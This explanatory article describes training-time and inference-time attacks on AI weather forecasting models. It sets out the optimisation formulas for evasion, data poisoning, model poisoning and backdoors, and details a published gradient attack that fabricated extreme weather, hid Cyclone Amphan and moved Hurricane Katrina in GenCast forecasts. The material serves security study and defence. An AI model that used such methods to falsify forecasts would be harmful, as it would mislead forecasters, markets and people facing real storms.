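# Training-time and inference-time attacks on data-driven weather forecasting models

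## How a data-driven weather forecast is trained and run

A data-driven weather forecasting model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes, and forecasts without solving physical equations. Older, physics-based models compute forecasts from equations of atmospheric motion, a method also called numerical weather prediction. Since 2025, two of the world's main forecasting centres, the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), have run data-driven models every day alongside their physics-based ones. Much of the appeal is that data-driven models need less computing power. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that NOAA's data-driven ensemble (a set of parallel forecasts) needs 9% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent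 and, in early results, stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours further ahead.

A data-driven weather forecasting model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It contains many millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets the parameters. After that they stay fixed, and the model turns a description of the present atmosphere into a forecast. An attacker who wants the forecast to be wrong can therefore tamper with the past weather data used in training, the parameters, or the description of the present atmosphere. Security researchers call the first two training-time attacks and the third an inference-time attack (inference means running the trained model). Nobody had reported either kind outside research by February 2026, according to *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and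 Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden produced for ECMWF.

### From measurement to warning

A forecast begins with observations, which are single measurements made by a land station, balloon, aircraft, ship, buoy or satellite. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that go into a forecast, according to Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), whose *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* presents what they describe as the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting. A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, while a geostationary one watches a single large area almost continuously. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 satellites under US agencies and the US Navy, 14 under the European organisations EUMETSAT and ESA, and 3 under Chinese agencies, so every forecasting centre depends on instruments that other governments control.

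Instruments fail and transmissions get corrupted, so a forecasting centre screens observations before using them. A typical check compares a reading with a recent forecast for the same place and time, and discards the reading if the difference is implausibly large. These checks are meant to catch faults, but they also limit an attacker, whose false readings have to stay within the range of ordinary error. Imgrund and colleagues apply this limit in their attack by allowing only changes smaller than the normal variation of each weather variable.

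The observations that pass are still scattered unevenly over the globe, and a forecasting model needs a value for every variable at every point of a grid. Data assimilation fills the grid by combining the observations with a short earlier forecast, which meteorologists call the background. In its standard variational form, the procedure searches for the atmospheric state $x$ that minimises

$$J(x) = (x - x_b)^T B^{-1} (x - x_b) + (y - H(x))^T R^{-1} (y - H(x)).$$

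Here $x_b$ is the background, the short earlier forecast, and $y$ is the set of observations. The function $H$ converts a gridded state into the values the instruments would have measured if that state were true. The matrix $B$ describes the error that the centre expects in the background, and $R$ describes the error it expects in the observations. Because the formula divides each mismatch by the expected error, the solution stays closer to whichever source the centre expects to be more accurate.

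A made-up case with one grid point shows how this reduces the effect of a false reading. Suppose the background gives 10 °C, a thermometer beside the grid point falsely reads 13 °C, and both have a typical error of 1 °C. The minimum is halfway between them, at 11.5 °C. With two more equally good thermometers that read 10 °C, the minimum drops to 10.75 °C. The false reading now shifts the minimum by only 0.75 °C, and additional correct readings nearby would reduce the shift further.

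Data assimilation produces the analysis, the gridded estimate of the present atmosphere from which a forecast starts. ECMWF starts its data-driven system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), from the same operational analysis as its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Software first interpolates the fields from a grid spacing of about 0.1° to a coarser one of about 31 km. The ensemble version now in operation takes temperature, wind, vertical velocity and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure surface) at 14 pressure levels, humidity at 12 of them, and a set of surface, soil and ocean-wave fields.

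AIFS does not take in raw observations. A falsified measurement must first get through a physics-based assimilation system, and if it does, it alters the starting point of both the physics-based and the data-driven forecast. An attacker inside the centre's computers could instead change the interpolated fields directly, which would affect only the data-driven forecast. ECMWF is still developing direct-observation models, which forecast from observations without a separate data assimilation step, so a falsified measurement would not have to get through that step first.

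From the analysis, AIFS moves the atmosphere forward six hours at a time. Its input is a pair of states, the present one and the one from six hours before. If $x_t$ is the present state, $x_{t-1}$ the earlier one and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, one step computes

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_{t-1},\, x_t),$$

and the next step takes $x_t$ and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ as its input. A 15-day forecast needs 60 such steps. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the same loop: in training the model learns to advance from one analysis to the next, and in forecasting it runs on its own predictions. GenCast, the Google model that Imgrund and colleagues attacked, also computes each step from two successive states. A change in either of the starting states passes through every later step and can fade or grow as it goes. An attacker who wants a false storm on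 day five needs a small change that grows.

Forecasters can learn little about a forecast's uncertainty from a single run, so centres run an ensemble of slightly different forecasts and count the outcomes. If 20 of 50 members predict a gale at a port, the chance of a gale is roughly 40%. GenCast creates the differences by drawing fresh random noise for each member. According to NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?*, a demonstration ensemble that NOAA built before its operational one instead varied the model's parameters, using 31 versions saved during training. An ensemble is, at least in principle, harder to attack, since misleading one member barely changes a probability. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that a change small enough to escape notice might mislead a single model but fail against a group of models.

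In the last stage, human forecasters at national weather services, which issue public warnings rather than ECMWF, compare several models before issuing a warning. *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025) explains the known faults of the data-driven output to operational forecasters. A forecaster who finds a hurricane in AIFS and none in any physics-based forecast has good reason to doubt it. This safeguard is weaker if the false data entered through the shared analysis, because the physics-based forecast may then be wrong as well. It may also be absent when a company feeds forecasts straight into a trading program or a wind-farm schedule, since there may be no forecaster in between.

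### From archive to finished model

A model needs a long record of analyses made with the same method to learn how one state of the atmosphere follows another. A centre's old operational analyses are poorly suited to this because the centre kept changing its assimilation system while it made them. Meteorologists avoid this problem by producing a reanalysis, in which they run one assimilation system over decades of stored observations. Most data-driven weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's global reanalysis.

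For the current AIFS ensemble, ECMWF used ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2022. The training software takes two successive states from the archive, has the model compute the state six hours after the second, and measures the gap between that forecast and the state that the archive holds for the later time. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. Over many repetitions it approaches the parameters that minimise

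$$\sum_t L\big(f_\theta(x_{t-1},\, x_t),\, x_{t+1}\big),$$

where $L$, the loss function, turns the gap into a single number. The archive supplies both the question, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and the correct answer, $x_{t+1}$, so nobody has to label anything by hand. It also means that a false value in the archive can act as a wrong answer when it stands in $x_{t+1}$ and as part of a misleading question when it stands in $x_{t-1}$ or $x_t$.

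The loss function visibly affects the forecasts. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes AIFS Single, the version that makes one forecast at a time. It learns by minimising the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the training data. A storm forecast in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the model put it and once where it really was. Models learn to avoid this double penalty by smoothing their longer-range forecasts. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, uses a loss function that scores the whole range of outcomes.

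Training on ERA5 took 300,000 steps of 16 examples each. At four analyses a day, 44 years contain about 64,000 starting times, so training used each one about 75 times on average. ECMWF then fine-tuned AIFS ENS on operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more recent dataset. This phase took 7,900 steps, under 3% of the number in the first phase.

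This phase is needed because ERA5 and today's operational analyses differ in small systematic ways, and a model trained on one does worse when it starts from the other. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the existing AIFS made errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the analyses of IFS Cycle 50r1, a new version of ECMWF's physics-based system. They removed most of this increase by including experimental analyses from the new cycle in the fine-tuning, though the only ones available covered mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024.

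Most of the training data come from ERA5, an archive that researchers everywhere use, but the final phase uses newer data, some of it experimental and covering only a few months. No later training on other data dilutes what the model learns in that phase. Changes to the assimilation system can also require further fine-tuning on new data, so checking the training data once is not enough. These facts complicate any argument that relies on ERA5's age and fame.

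Clare and colleagues built AIFS with an open-source toolkit called Anemoi. ECMWF released both versions of the trained model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models. Anyone with a suitable computer can download the parameters for free and run the forecast.

Such openness lets one centre build on another's work. NOAA built its main data-driven model by fine-tuning Google DeepMind's GraphCast with data from its own Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS), according to NOAA's *Change Log*. NOAA says the parameters of the related demonstration ensemble reflect ERA5, ECMWF's high-resolution operational data, and NOAA's own analyses. A flaw in any of these datasets, or in Google DeepMind's published parameters, could in principle have affected a US government forecast.

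### Models in operation

Both centres now run a single forecast and an ensemble, and NOAA adds a hybrid.

| System | Centre | In operation | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | Since February 2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | One forecast, four times a day, to 15 days |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Since mid-2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | 50 perturbed members and one control run, to 15 days |
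| AIGFS | NOAA | Since December 2025 | One forecast from a fine-tuned GraphCast |
| AIGEFS | NOAA | Since December 2025 | 31-member ensemble |
| HGEFS | NOAA | Since December 2025 | 62 members: AIGEFS together with the physics-based ensemble GEFS |

ECMWF (2026) plans the next version of its physics-based system for the second quarter of 2027, so AIFS version 2 is still the current one in late 2026. With the May upgrade, ECMWF also stopped its experimental runs of the outside models Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Other weather services also have data-driven models. GenCast is on neither centre's list of operational systems, which matters when experiments on it are used as evidence about operational forecasts.

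### Where an attacker can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the current vocabulary for attacks of this sort. It classifies them by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by what the attacker controls and knows. Much of the vocabulary comes from image recognition, where a successful attack makes a model misclassify a picture. A weather forecast consists of numbers on a grid rather than categories, so an attacker has to decide what counts as success, for example a forecast of winds above a certain speed over a certain city.

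An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model so that its output is wrong in a way the attacker chooses. The change, called a perturbation, is kept within a size limit, called the budget, so that the altered input stays close to the genuine one. Attackers could alter the input to AIFS at points ranging from the instrument in orbit to the interpolated analysis in the centre's computers. Imgrund and colleagues list sabotage by insiders, interference with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and deliberate falsification by a satellite's own operator. However, their experiments change the finished grid directly, so they do not test whether a false measurement would survive data assimilation.

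Data poisoning changes a model's training data, either by altering existing examples or by inserting new ones. An attacker might target the reanalysis, the recent analyses used for fine-tuning, or a copy of either on the training computers. A false observation that enters today's operational analysis may also end up in a fine-tuning dataset years later, so one act of tampering could in principle work as evasion now and as poisoning afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from poisoning that affects only a few selected cases. General damage usually shows up in the performance scores that weather centres routinely compute, but a model that fails only for one kind of storm in one region could pass the same tests.

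Model poisoning changes a model's parameters, either directly or through the updates that participants send when several parties train one model together. Vassilev and colleagues find it mostly in joint training and in supply chains, where one organisation adopts a component from another. NOAA's use of GraphCast is an example of such a supply chain. An attacker could also change the parameters on the computer used for training or during their transfer to the operational system.

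A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Otherwise the model forecasts normally, and routine verification does not detect the backdoor. An attacker can plant one through the training data or the model's parameters, but must also put the pattern into the forecast input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and later input. An attacker could therefore have to break into a weather centre's systems twice, perhaps years apart.

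Attacks are classified by what the attacker knows, separately from what the attacker can change. White-box access means full knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters. With black-box access the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and grey-box access covers everything in between. The NIST definition, from Vassilev and colleagues, also requires knowledge of the training data for a white-box attack, while Mahendran and colleagues require only the parameters. Someone who has downloaded AIFS but lacks ECMWF's experimental analyses would therefore be a grey-box attacker under the first definition and a white-box attacker under the second. Work on weather models generally uses the narrower definition.

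The leading weather forecasting models are public, and both Imgrund and colleagues and Mahendran and colleagues consider white-box access a realistic assumption for them. In most fields it is a worst-case assumption, useful for testing but rare in practice. An attacker can download AIFS, work out which false input would do the most damage, and rehearse the attack as often as needed. To change ECMWF's forecasts, the attacker still has to alter something that ECMWF receives or stores.

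### Motives and the claim at issue

The most obvious motive for an attack is money, because weather forecasts affect prices in energy, agriculture and commodity trading. A trader who knew in advance that a forecast would be wrong could profit from the market's reaction. Mahendran and colleagues also mention insurance and real estate, though there they mean climate change projections more than short-term forecasts. An attacker could also profit on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a city's highest temperature of the day. A hostile state might want to cause alarm with a false forecast of disaster, or hide a real disaster until it is too late to evacuate, and some states have their own weather satellites whose data they could falsify.

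Mahendran and colleagues wrote their white paper under ECMWF's part of Destination Earth, a European Union programme, and two ECMWF specialists reviewed it, but the views are the authors' own. They consider data poisoning impractical, except perhaps against systems that retrain continuously, because the attacker needs access to the training data and any change to well-documented historical data such as ERA5 would be easy to detect. They consider evasion a more serious threat than poisoning.

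## What the attacker computes in each kind of attack

Mahendran and colleagues rank evasion above poisoning mostly on grounds of access. An attacker with access still has to work out which change to make, and this calculation differs a good deal between attacks. Researchers write each attack as an optimisation problem, a search for the values that minimise some function. Training is also such a search, which varies the parameters to minimise the forecast error. An attacker replaces the forecast error with another goal and varies the input, the training data or the parameters.

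Let $F_\theta(x)$ be the complete forecast made by applying the one-step model $f_\theta$ repeatedly, from the starting states $x$ to the hour the attacker is targeting. The attacker's loss $A$ maps this forecast to a single number that is low when the forecast is what the attacker wants.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed and the attacker looks for a perturbation $d$ of the input:

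$$\min_{d}\; A\big(F_\theta(x+d)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|d\|$ measures the size of the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The perturbation has one entry for every value in the input. The version of GenCast that Imgrund and colleagues attacked takes two states as input, each with more than 5 million values, so the attacker chooses over 10 million numbers at once.

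The loss $A$ specifies the attacker's goal. To produce a false gale over London, Imgrund and colleagues set $A$ to the negative of the lowest forecast wind speed among the grid points between 51° and 52° north and within 1° of the Greenwich meridian. Making $A$ small then makes even the calmest point in the box windy. An attacker can also aim at exact values. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss $\|F_\theta(x+d)-t\|^2$, the squared difference between the forecast and a complete false weather map $t$. The least demanding goal, which *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) calls untargeted, is to push the forecast as far as possible from the original in any direction.

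The attacker also chooses the budget, which limits the perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues cap the standard deviation of the perturbation for each weather variable and require it to average zero over the grid, so the attacker cannot, for example, warm the whole planet. Arif and colleagues restrict the perturbation to chosen variables and a chosen region, and add penalties for extreme values and abrupt jumps. When they left out the penalty for abrupt jumps, the perturbation appeared as a visible patch over the target area, so a change that is small by one measure can still be conspicuous by another.

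To find $d$, the attacker computes the gradient of $A$, which measures how much $A$ would change if each input value moved slightly. The attacker shifts every value a little in the direction that lowers $A$, scales the perturbation down if it exceeds the budget, runs the forecast again and repeats. Imgrund and colleagues do this 50 times per attack. They approximate the gradient because GenCast forms its forecast by removing random noise over 40 steps, and an exact gradient through all of them would take too much computing.

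Random changes of similar size would probably achieve much less. Arif and colleagues note that FourCastNet, the Nvidia model they attack, gave almost the same average forecast when its developers added random noise to the starting state. Averaging hides some of the spread between individual runs, so this is only weak evidence about any single forecast.

### Data poisoning

A data poisoner cannot touch the forecast input and has to work through training:

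$$\min_{P}\; A\big(F_{\theta^*(P)}(x')\big), \qquad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(u,v)\in D\cup P} L\big(f_\theta(u),\,v\big).$$

$D$ is the set of clean training examples and $P$ is the set of examples the attacker adds. Each example consists of two successive states, together written $u$, and the state $v$ that followed them. The formula on the right describes ordinary training by a forecasting centre that doesn't know its data is contaminated, and $\theta^*(P)$ denotes the resulting parameters. $x'$ is the starting state of some future forecast.

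To judge a candidate set $P$, the attacker has to know which model would result from training on it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, solved this problem for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their procedure adjusts one poisoned example, retrains the model, moves on to the next example, and stops when further rounds no longer help. This is practical because a linear model retrains almost instantly. AIFS takes much longer to train, so an attacker could hardly retrain it for every trial and would need a shortcut, perhaps a smaller stand-in model.

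The budget usually limits how many examples the attacker controls and keeps their values within the normal range. According to Jagielski and colleagues, studies rarely assume that the attacker controls more than 20% of the training data. Their experiments aim only at general damage, but the same formula covers a selective failure if the attacker evaluates $A$ only on the chosen cases.

In weather forecasting, nobody knows $x'$ in advance, so a poisoner who wants to hide a hurricane years from now has to choose examples that would work for many possible hurricanes, for instance by averaging $A$ over past ones.

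### Model poisoning

An attacker who can change the parameters directly has no inner training problem to solve. The difficulty is to keep everything else the same. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, handle this with a loss in two parts, which they apply to classifiers of images and text. For a model that outputs numbers, the equivalent is

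$$\min_{\Delta}\; A\big(F_{\theta+\Delta}(x^*)\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in C}\big\|F_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-F_\theta(x)\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the parameters and $x^*$ is an input on which the attacker wants the model to fail, such as one that contains a backdoor's trigger pattern. The sum runs over a collection $C$ of ordinary inputs and penalises any difference between the altered model's forecasts and the original's. $\lambda$ weights this penalty, and a large value protects the model's ordinary skill but may weaken the attack. Garg and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ to limit the change to any single parameter.

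In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) pick particular images, without using a trigger, and look for the fewest or smallest parameter changes that make a classifier mislabel only those images. They consider this harder than evasion, which changes a single input, because changing a parameter can affect every output. In the networks they tested, they could change the labels of only about 10 images at once. They also had the images in advance, but a future state of the atmosphere is unknown, so in a weather model $x^*$ would have to be a trigger or a general type of weather.

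### A model with one parameter

A very small model makes the costs concrete. Suppose the forecast is $y=a\,x$, with a single parameter $a$. The training data are 1,000 pairs that all lie on the line $y=0.9x$, and the average of $x^2$ is 1. Least-squares training gives

$$a=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{900}{1000}=0.9,$$

so the forecast at $x=3$ is 2.7. The attacker wants it to be 3.0.

In an evasion attack, the attacker solves $0.9\,(3+d)=3.0$ for the input change $d$, which gives $d=0.33$. The parameter stays at 0.9, so the next forecast is correct if nobody tampers with its input.

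With data poisoning, the attacker has to raise $a$ to 1.0. Suppose the attacker adds ten pairs at $x=3$, each with the same false value $q$. Training now gives

$$a=\frac{900+30q}{1000+90},$$

which equals 1.0 when $q=6.33$. The correct value is 2.7, so each added pair has to be wrong by 3.63, about eleven times the shift that evasion needed. Every later forecast also comes out 11% too high, whatever the value of $x$. A weather archive has a fixed number of hours, so a real attacker would more likely alter existing entries than add new ones. Falsifying ten existing pairs at $x=3$ would take an error of 3.33 each, which is only slightly less.

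More clean data make the attack harder. With 10,000 clean pairs and the same ten added ones, each false value has to be wrong by 33.6, which even a crude check would catch. Adding 100 pairs instead of ten would bring the error back to 3.63, because in this model the required error depends on the attacker's share of the data.

With model poisoning, the attacker overwrites 0.9 with 1.0. All other forecasts again rise by 11%, and no value of $\lambda$ can prevent this because the model has no second parameter to compensate. Poisoning can do similarly broad damage to linear models with more parameters. In a medical example by Jagielski and colleagues, who aimed for general disruption, poisoning changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 75% of patients, by 93% on average.

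The most important property of a large network, which the example leaves out, is that it can learn a rare pattern without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Adding a second parameter shows how. Let the forecast be $y=a\,x+b\,z$, where $z$ is 1 if an unusual feature is present in the input and 0 otherwise. None of the clean pairs has the feature. The attacker adds ten pairs with $x=3$, $z=1$ and $y=3.0$. The values $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$ then fit all the data perfectly. Each false value is wrong by only 0.3, and forecasts without the feature stay correct. The fit is the same with 1,000 clean pairs or a million.

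Real networks have to discover such a feature during training, so a single example may not be enough, but the number required can still be small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), 5 examples among about 600,000 planted a backdoor in a face recognition system. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough when fine-tuning language models, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of vulnerability to the ability of large networks to memorise outliers while performing almost as well on normal data.

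These results do not necessarily apply to weather models, which predict quantities rather than categories or words. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) identified only one earlier study of poisoning in regression, by Jagielski and colleagues, and none that tested a neural network. Still, the results are reason enough not to assume that ERA5 is so large that a few false entries would have no effect.

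### Timing, persistence, precision and knowledge

| | Evasion | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | In the forecast made from the altered input | After the centre trains and installs a new model | When the centre runs the altered parameters |
| Effect lasts | Usually one forecast | Until retraining removes it | Until the centre replaces the parameters |
| Attacker can choose | Date, place and variable | A type of weather, perhaps in one region | A type of weather, perhaps in one region |
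| Attacker must know | Parameters and starting state | Something about the training data and method | Parameters and typical inputs |
| Calculation | New for each forecast | Once | Once |

Mahendran and colleagues consider it a drawback of poisoning that it affects only future models. The delay can be long. Version 2 of AIFS Single came into operation about 15 months after version 1. Poisoning is therefore no use to a trader who wants a wrong wind forecast next week, but the delay might not matter to a government that wants a rival's forecasts to fail in a certain kind of storm, whatever year it comes.

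Evasion can also affect later forecasts, depending on where the attacker intervenes. A change to the interpolated fields inside the centre's computers affects only the forecast run from them. But if a false observation shifts the analysis, it also shifts the short forecast made from that analysis. This short forecast is the background for the next round of data assimilation, so the error may persist until correct observations remove it.

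A successful attacker needs to make the forecast wrong in the chosen area and period and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Deng and colleagues measure these separately by summing the absolute differences between the altered forecast and the attacker's target inside that area and period, and between the altered and original forecasts everywhere else. An attack with a low error inside and a high error outside produces the intended change, but a forecaster could notice the changes elsewhere. Evasion attacks can also spill over in this way. When Imgrund and colleagues targeted the eastern part of the European heat wave of 2006, the extreme temperatures also disappeared from neighbouring areas.

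An attacker who poisons the training data cannot directly choose the date of the failure, because it occurs whenever the right kind of weather does. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the date, but only if they can also put the trigger into the input on that day.

Imgrund et al., Arif et al. and Deng et al. all assume white-box access to the model. An evasion attacker also needs the starting state, which the usual definition of white-box access does not mention. Imgrund et al. calculated their perturbations from ERA5 states for 2022 that were already complete. Against a live forecast, the attacker would have to finish before the centre had produced its analysis, and would probably have to work from an estimate, such as an earlier forecast for the same hour. How much this would weaken the attack depends on how sensitive the perturbation is to small errors in $x$.

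A data poisoner can work with less information. In the black-box version of the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker knows the learning method but not the training data, and collects substitute data instead. Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of either the model or its training data. For most weather models, a poisoner would not need substitute data, because ERA5 is public. Model poisoning falls in between. The attacker needs the parameters and the ability to overwrite them, but can test the altered model thoroughly before anyone else runs it. A data poisoner cannot do this because the model has not been trained yet.

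The evasion attacker has to repeat the 50 rounds of calculation for every new date and place. Imgrund and colleagues ran theirs on a server with four graphics processors, so the computing power needed is unlikely to stop a well-funded attacker. The attacker also has to break into the input data again for each new forecast, and risks getting caught each time.

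## Changing GenCast's forecasts through its input

Mahendran and colleagues consider evasion the more serious threat, and the only attack on a weather model they describe in support is the one on GenCast by Imgrund and colleagues. Earlier attacks in this area targeted renewable energy forecasts and assumed that the attacker could rewrite either the forecast itself or the records of past power generation. Imgrund and colleagues changed only the forecast's starting state, and only very slightly, though the exact size of the change is harder to establish than their abstract suggests.

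### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail on GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model. It begins each 12-hour forecast step with a grid of random noise and gradually turns the noise into a weather map. If $z_i$ is the map after $i$ denoising steps and $s_i$ is the amount of noise left in it, the next denoising step computes

$$z_{i+1} = g(x_{t-1},\, x_t,\, z_i,\, s_i,\, s_{i+1}),$$

where $g$ is the trained network. The two known states of the atmosphere, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, enter every one of these steps and steer the noise towards weather that could plausibly follow from them. After 40 steps no noise remains, and the map is the forecast for 12 hours ahead.

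A two-day forecast repeats this four times, for a total of 160 network runs. An attacker would have to backpropagate through all 160 to get an exact gradient, which Imgrund and colleagues consider computationally infeasible. GenCast's developers avoided the same problem by training the network on single denoising steps with randomly chosen noise levels.

An attacker can use that shortcut by picking one noise level, removing all the noise in a single step and taking the gradient of the result. Existing attacks on diffusion models do this, but Imgrund and colleagues found it unreliable for weather. The effect of a perturbation depends on the random noise from which the forecast began, so a change that produces a gale with one draw may do little with another. The input can also alter the map a great deal at high noise levels but hardly at all when little noise is left, because the map is then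 nearly finished. A gradient taken at one random noise level therefore varies widely from one round of the search to the next.

The attack uses a few noise levels instead of one or all 40. It divides the noise schedule into equal parts, draws one level from each, and denoises from the highest level drawn to the lowest and then to zero. The experiments used two levels, one from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the quieter half, so a two-day forecast took 8 runs of the network instead of 160. Each of the 50 rounds of the search draws new levels and new noise, so the resulting perturbation works for many random draws.

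### The loss and the limit on the perturbation

Imgrund and colleagues build the attacker's loss from two interchangeable parts:

$$A(F) = V\big(S(F)\big).$$

The function $S$ selects a region's grid points from the forecast $F$, and $V$ turns the weather at those points into one number. For the false gale over London, $S$ selects the box around the city and $V$ returns the negative of the lowest wind speed there. An attacker who wants to hide rain over Bangladesh replaces only $S$ and $V$ in the algorithm.

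After each round, a projection brings the perturbation back within its limits. Let $d_v$ be the perturbation of one variable, such as temperature at one pressure level, and let $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ be its average and standard deviation over the grid. The projection is

$$\Pi_\varepsilon(d_v) = (d_v - \mu_v)\,\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\, \sigma_v)}{\sigma_v}.$$

Suppose a temperature perturbation averages 0.02 °C with a standard deviation of 0.10 °C, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 °C. The projection subtracts 0.02 °C everywhere and then halves what remains. If the standard deviation had been below 0.05 °C, the projection would only have subtracted the average.

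The zero average reflects the attacker's access to only a small part of the observations. The projection controls only the average and the overall spread, so a perturbation can still be large in one place if it is tiny elsewhere, and it can warm all of Europe if it cools other places by the same total amount.

Two standard refinements make the search more efficient. Momentum combines each new gradient with earlier ones, which evens out the randomness. A schedule shrinks the step size from twice the budget in the first round to about a fiftieth of the budget in the last, so the search makes large changes early and then converges.

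### False extremes in 100 cities

Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each site they picked a random target time in 2022 and took the real weather from ERA5 on a one-degree grid of 65,160 points. They altered the input two days before the target time and tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature or 12-hour precipitation at the site. They judged the outcome by the median of five GenCast ensemble members.

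An attack counted as successful if it pushed the variable past a threshold for extreme weather. The threshold was calculated by finding the normal value for each place and day of the year, taking the largest departure from normal in each year, finding the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaging it over the globe. The paper describes the result as the top 1% of measurements, but it is much stricter, because a place exceeds the 99th percentile of its yearly maxima in only about one year in a hundred. The threshold is also the same everywhere, although large departures in temperature are much more common in a continental climate than on the equator.

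To reach the thresholds, the attack had to increase the noise by about 0.08% on average for wind and temperature, and by less than 0.05% for precipitation, well below the permitted maximum of 0.25%. At the maximum, it raised wind speed by 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour precipitation by 221 mm. These figures appear to be averages over the sites, since the published curves are. The increase in wind speed alone matches the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. An attacker would probably not want to go this far, because a forecaster who sees the temperature jump by 24.6 °C from the previous forecast will suspect a fault. The noise needed to just reach the thresholds is therefore a better guide to the danger.

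Sites farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise, though even the most resistant site needed less than the maximum. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the grid's points lie closer together towards the poles. Using the same threshold everywhere may also contribute, because moist tropical air can produce extreme rain more readily.

All five ensemble members start from the same altered input and differ only in their random noise. When their median passes the threshold, at least three of them forecast the false event. This weakens the suggestion by Mahendran and colleagues that combining forecasts might protect against such attacks, at least when the ensemble is one model run repeatedly from one state. An ensemble of different models, or one whose members start from different states as in AIFS ENS, could still be harder to attack successfully.

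Imgrund and colleagues compared their method with AdvDM and DP-Attacker, two existing attacks on diffusion models that each use a single noise level. AdvDM was designed to stop image generators from imitating artists, and DP-Attacker to disrupt diffusion models that control robots. Neither attack reached the threshold for wind or precipitation within the permitted noise, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature.

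They also removed parts of their method to see what each contributes, testing on 200 of their 1,500 combinations of targets and settings. The table gives the average change in the forecast as a percentage of the change the full attack produced.

| Version of the attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and step schedule | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
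| Without several noise levels | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

Using several noise levels matters most to the attack's effect. But even the crudest version of the attack kept more than half of the effect on wind and temperature, so GenCast's randomness protects it only modestly. An attacker without the new algorithm would need more noise but would still change the forecasts, except perhaps for rain.

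### Hiding and moving real storms

An attacker can also try to conceal dangerous weather. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on three historical events, altering the input two and a half days before each peaked. GenCast forecast all three correctly from the unaltered input.

Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. Perturbing GenCast's input to minimize precipitation produced a forecast with no rain in the target region. The intermediate steps would have looked plausible to a forecaster, because they showed the storm raining itself out over the ocean and weakening before it reached land.

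The altered forecast for the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing. The loss pushed temperatures as low as possible, so the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the height of a record-breaking summer. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid this by targeting a specific, unremarkable temperature.

For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they tried to move the forecast storm. Their loss rewarded low wind speed at the real landfall site near New Orleans and high wind speed at another site on the coast. The forecast track bent away from New Orleans towards the chosen site. They traced the track by the lowest air pressure at sea level, which was not part of the loss, so the perturbation moved the whole storm and not only its winds.

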